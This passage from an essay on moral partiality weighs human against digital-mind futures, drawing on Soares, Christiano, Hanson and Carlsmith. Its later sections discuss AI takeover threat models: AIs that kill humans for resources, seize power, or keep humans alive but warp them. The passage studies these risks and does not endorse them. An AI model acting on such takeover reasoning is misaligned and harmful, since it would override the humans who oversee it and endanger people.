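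Whether to create such minds is a separate question. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* reports the paper's view that we probably should if adding happy people makes the world better. Once the minds exist, though, people who aren't utilitarians also have to take their claims seriously. A government that gives medicine to those who would benefit most might have to give all of it to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this. They say that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe and that respecting those interests naively could be a disaster for humanity, so we should plan carefully which minds to create.

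### Cowen's invaders and the quarrel between Page and Musk

The economist Tyler Cowen put a simpler challenge to utilitarians in a 2022 lecture on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Suppose aliens invade the Earth to get rid of us and use our resources. A utilitarian apparently has to work out whether the aliens would be happier here than we are before choosing a side. Cowen would fight for the humans and thinks the calculation is irrelevant.

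A utilitarian could answer that invaders usually cause great misery, but Cowen can stipulate that these won't. A better reply might be to accept the conclusion and deny that our readiness to fight is evidence against it, as Singer did with the visitors Williams imagined.

Still, we can't learn much about partiality from Cowen's example, because we may defend ourselves against human attackers too. To find out whether people favour their own kind, we should ask about aliens who want to settle an empty planet that humans were hoping to use. Most people would probably like humans to have it, but few would think this preference justified a war.

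Larry Page, a founder of Google, and Elon Musk had a similar disagreement, which the physicist Max Tegmark describes in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Page argued that digital life was the natural next step in evolution and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how Page could be sure that these minds wouldn't destroy everything we care about. According to Tegmark, Page at times accused Musk of being a speciesist for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

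The New York Times reported in 2023 that this happened at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013 and says Musk cheerfully admitted to being pro-human. Since these accounts come mostly from Musk and other guests, we should be careful about attributing an exact view to Page.

If Tegmark remembered the exchange correctly, Page's accusation didn't answer Musk's question. A person can give equal weight to equal interests, whatever a mind is made of, and still ask whether there will be any interests left to satisfy. The accusation does apply to someone who calls herself pro-human and means that digital minds would matter less even if their lives went well.

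### Soares on why cosmopolitan values don't come free

When Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that people must make AI care about the right things, listeners often respond as Page did and ask why he is so attached to human values. He thinks they have misunderstood him. He would count it as a win if strange minds filled the future and had their own sort of fun, in ways he could barely follow.

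Soares distinguishes narrow desires from inclusive ones. He likes vanilla ice cream, but he doesn't mind whether an AI does. He also wants everyone to have the ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to get whatever alien things they want. Humans have this inclusive desire, even though it is about others. If we met an ant queen on another planet, we might be fond of her and hope that she got what she wanted, but that wouldn't make her fond of us. Soares concludes that intelligence alone doesn't produce cosmopolitan values, meaning concern for minds of every kind, so somebody has to put them into an AI.

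He has no objection to Strange, though his position is easily mistaken for a preference for Garden. He expects that an AI built without these values would create neither world. It might fill the universe with machinery that enjoys nothing, which would be a waste.

In the terms of the earlier calculation, Soares thinks that *p*, the chance that the experience is good, is very low for whatever an arbitrary AI would create. Suppose such a world would be worth 500 per life if the experience were good and nothing otherwise. If *p* is 0.01, its expected total is 50 billion. Garden's total is 500 billion even when *w* is 1, so a completely impartial person would choose Garden.

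Soares's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence guarantees a worthwhile future. It doesn't justify rejecting digital minds known to be flourishing, and it depends on his being right about the odds. Some critics expect reflective minds to converge on valuing good experience. Others think that AI systems that had to cooperate with each other might come to care about others, as humans perhaps did. Neither prediction is absurd, but it would be reckless to hand over the future based on either.

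### Christiano on small amounts of kindness

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepts that concern for other minds isn't guaranteed, but disagrees about how likely an AI is to care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms.

Christiano points out that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. People kill cows to get something else, but they wouldn't do it for no reason. He thinks humanity would use more than a millionth of its resources to help weak beings get what they want. A powerful AI might need only a trillionth of its resources to leave humans alone or make their lives good. Humans are our one clear example of an intelligent species, and they have some of this kindness, so he finds it strange to be confident that AI would have a million times less.

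Even a trillionth of the future would be large. Carlsmith cites an estimate that we could reach about twenty billion galaxies. A trillionth of that is a fiftieth of a galaxy, which could easily contain a billion stars.

Soares replies that there are many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and that most of them would turn out badly for us. An AI might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. He also doubts that humans have the kindness Christiano describes. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would be more inclined to teach them the meaning of friendship than to give them what they wanted.

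Christiano answers that when someone hates the help they are given, the people helping usually try something else. This seems right about ordinary people, and leaving the aliens alone is always an option. The exchange persuaded Soares to take more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep humans alive but warp them into something it preferred.

Another objection to Christiano, central to the dispute about Garden, is that a mind that reflected for long enough might see no reason to favour creatures that happened to exist, and might replace them with better ones. Christiano calls this a claim about what reflection does to people, and he doesn't believe that humans would give up nearly all their kindness to existing beings. If he is right, something like Cohen's bias in favour of existing things would survive reflection and might protect us from more powerful minds that shared it.

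Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody.

### Whether fearing AI treats it as an alien other

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that partiality explains much of the disagreement about AI. He writes in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that people differ in how far they "other" the AIs, meaning how strongly they side with humans against them. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs his argument roughly like this:

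1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to kill people and seize power, and likelier to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. In fact, AIs are no likelier than future humans to do or be any of this.
3. Therefore, the greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

Carlsmith agrees that people often mistake harmless differences for dangerous ones, but he says some differences justify fear. If your neighbour Bob likes murdering people, it isn't prejudiced to worry about him getting power. Carlsmith also notes that it doesn't matter to researchers like Yudkowsky whether a mind is made of silicon, and that they are generally happy to care about an AI's welfare.

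The argument then depends on the second premise. Hanson expects AIs to think roughly as humans do, because companies will design them for jobs that humans do now, and he expects laws to restrain them as laws restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson draws these conclusions too quickly. An employee can fit into an office without sharing anyone's values there, and laws may not restrain AIs that have most of the power.

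Hanson has a better argument about future humans. Values have changed enormously over the centuries, and he thinks this was mostly because of competition and accident rather than careful reasoning. If this continues, our descendants may have values we would find horrifying or pointless. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us.

Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad not to have been replaced by someone with different values. Creatures who loved suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered with *their* creation. A better test would be whether the Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad that they hadn't controlled us. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if we could show him why slavery is wrong. But if Hanson is right that reason had little to do with the change in values, the Greeks might be horrified by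 us even after reflection, and we would have the same grounds to dread our descendants.

Anyone who prefers Garden because she expects its people to share her values faces a problem if value is fragile. In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith considers Yudkowsky's idea that it is, so that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing. If so, other people are a threat as well as AIs. Two utilitarians with slightly different theories of pleasure might want to fill the universe with different kinds of hedonium, and each would regard the other's as worthless. A woman might not even trust herself after reading a moving book, since it could have changed her values.

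Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and doubts some of the assumptions behind it. But it shows that strictly demanding familiar goods isn't the same as demanding a human future. In ten generations, the people of Garden might find singing embarrassing, and the music teacher would then have to decide whether to let them stop.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith thinks arguments about who should get the universe often leave out a familiar part of morality, which concerns how to treat people who want different things. He calls it niceness and associates it with liberalism and respect for boundaries. A nice person gives some weight to what others want simply because they want it. She doesn't have to satisfy every desire, and a sadist's may deserve no help at all.

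He imagines a sect of people who love paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, but they spend their spare money on paperclips and keep them in their gardens. A strict utilitarian would regard this as a waste, along with stamp collecting and bad television. A liberal would think that this is their own business, and that she may not take their paperclips merely because she could use the metal to make somebody happier.

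Carlsmith applies this to an example from Yudkowsky, who asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up in a computer belonging to very slow aliens. Yudkowsky's aliens had something like factory farming, which gave Fridman a reason to interfere. Carlsmith changes the case so that the aliens are peaceful, don't suffer, feel very little happiness and make paperclips all day. He thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, even if he could take over and put their factories to better use.

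Suppose the paperclip lovers are cleverer and harder-working than everyone else. Without breaking a law or cheating anybody, they come to own nearly everything and will eventually turn most of the galaxies into paperclips. Everyone else keeps a large and secure garden. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but only an attack by somebody else justifies fighting back. He distinguishes three things that people confuse when they talk about defeating minds with different values: defending yourself against an attacker, competing fairly with a peaceful rival, and attacking a peaceful rival because you would put the resources to better use.

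These distinctions also limit what humans may do. Carlsmith thinks that if humans already share the world with digital minds that have moral status, those minds should plausibly have some say in its future. Excluding them because they aren't human would be speciesism, and if having different values from ours were grounds for exclusion, many humans would be excluded too.

Carlsmith admits that respect for boundaries can't guarantee a good future. Everyone's rights could be safe in a world where love, beauty and even consciousness had gradually disappeared. He concludes that people who care about such things also need enough power to preserve them. A defender of Garden can agree, and can campaign, save money and raise children to that end, but she may not raid her neighbours.

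### What the combined sum leaves out

We can now put loyalty and doubt into the same calculation. Suppose a woman gives human welfare a weight *w* of 2. She also sets *p* at 0.5, so she thinks it equally likely that the experience of Strange is good or that it is worth nothing. In billions of units, the totals are:

| World | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Garden at 50 | 500 × 2 | 1,000 |
| Strange at 60 | 600 × 0.5 | 300 |
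| Strange at 500 | 5,000 × 0.5 | 2,500 |

She should choose Garden if a good life in Strange is worth 60, and Strange if it is worth 500. The two options are equal at 200. As before, a serious chance that life in Strange is terrible would count heavily in favour of Garden.

The sum is based on one world getting everything, but resources can usually be divided. Suppose that either world could use any share of the same resources, with its population shrinking in proportion. With Strange at 500, moving any share from Garden to Strange raises the total, so to maximise it she would have to leave the humans nothing. Keeping 1 per cent for them would let 100 million people live at 50 each and lower the total from 2,500 billion to 2,485 billion, a loss of only 0.6 per cent.

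Shulman and Bostrom suggest a more lopsided split, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by agreeing to this. Humans might be nearly as pleased as if they had everything, because 0.01 per cent of twenty billion galaxies is two million. It would be hard to defend someone who insisted on all twenty billion against the charge of selfishness.

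Under group prioritarianism, extra welfare counts for less when a group already has a lot, which gives us a reason to share for its own sake. If we take the square root of each group's total in the woman's calculation, the best division gives humans about 29 per cent. But this share depends on how we count groups. If Strange contained ten equally large kinds of being, each with its own claim, the human share would fall to about 4 per cent. It is hard to see why the number of kinds should matter so much.

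Coexistence requires two groups to live under common rules, which creates problems they could avoid by dividing the galaxies and never meeting. Ten million digital minds that doubled their number every month would outnumber Garden's 10 billion people within a year. If everyone had one vote, the humans would soon lose every election, without anyone breaking a promise or using force. Both sides would therefore have reason to agree on rules about copying beforehand.

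Coexistence would also let them learn about each other. Suppose the woman could find out whether life in Strange at 500 is good before committing most of the resources. Half the time she would learn that it is and choose Strange, for 5,000 billion. Otherwise she would choose Garden, for 1,000 billion. Her expected total is 3,000 billion, 500 billion more than if she chose Strange now. With Strange at 60 she would gain nothing by waiting, because out of loyalty she would choose Garden whatever she learned. Waiting has this value only if she can still change course without killing anyone, so nobody can yet depend on the uncommitted resources.

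The sum also doesn't account for consent. Suppose nine billion of Garden's ten billion people decide to have no children and leave their share of the resources to the beings of Strange, but the other billion want to stay and raise families. Respecting their refusal would reduce the total from 2,500 billion to 2,350 billion. Reaching the larger total would require taking resources that belong to the billion who refused, and the other nine billion can't consent on their behalf.

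Digital minds could refuse too, unless somebody designed them not to. An engineer might build minds that were delighted to serve humans or to be switched off when a newer model arrived. They would agree to anything we proposed, but only because they were designed to, so their agreement would do little to justify how we treated them.
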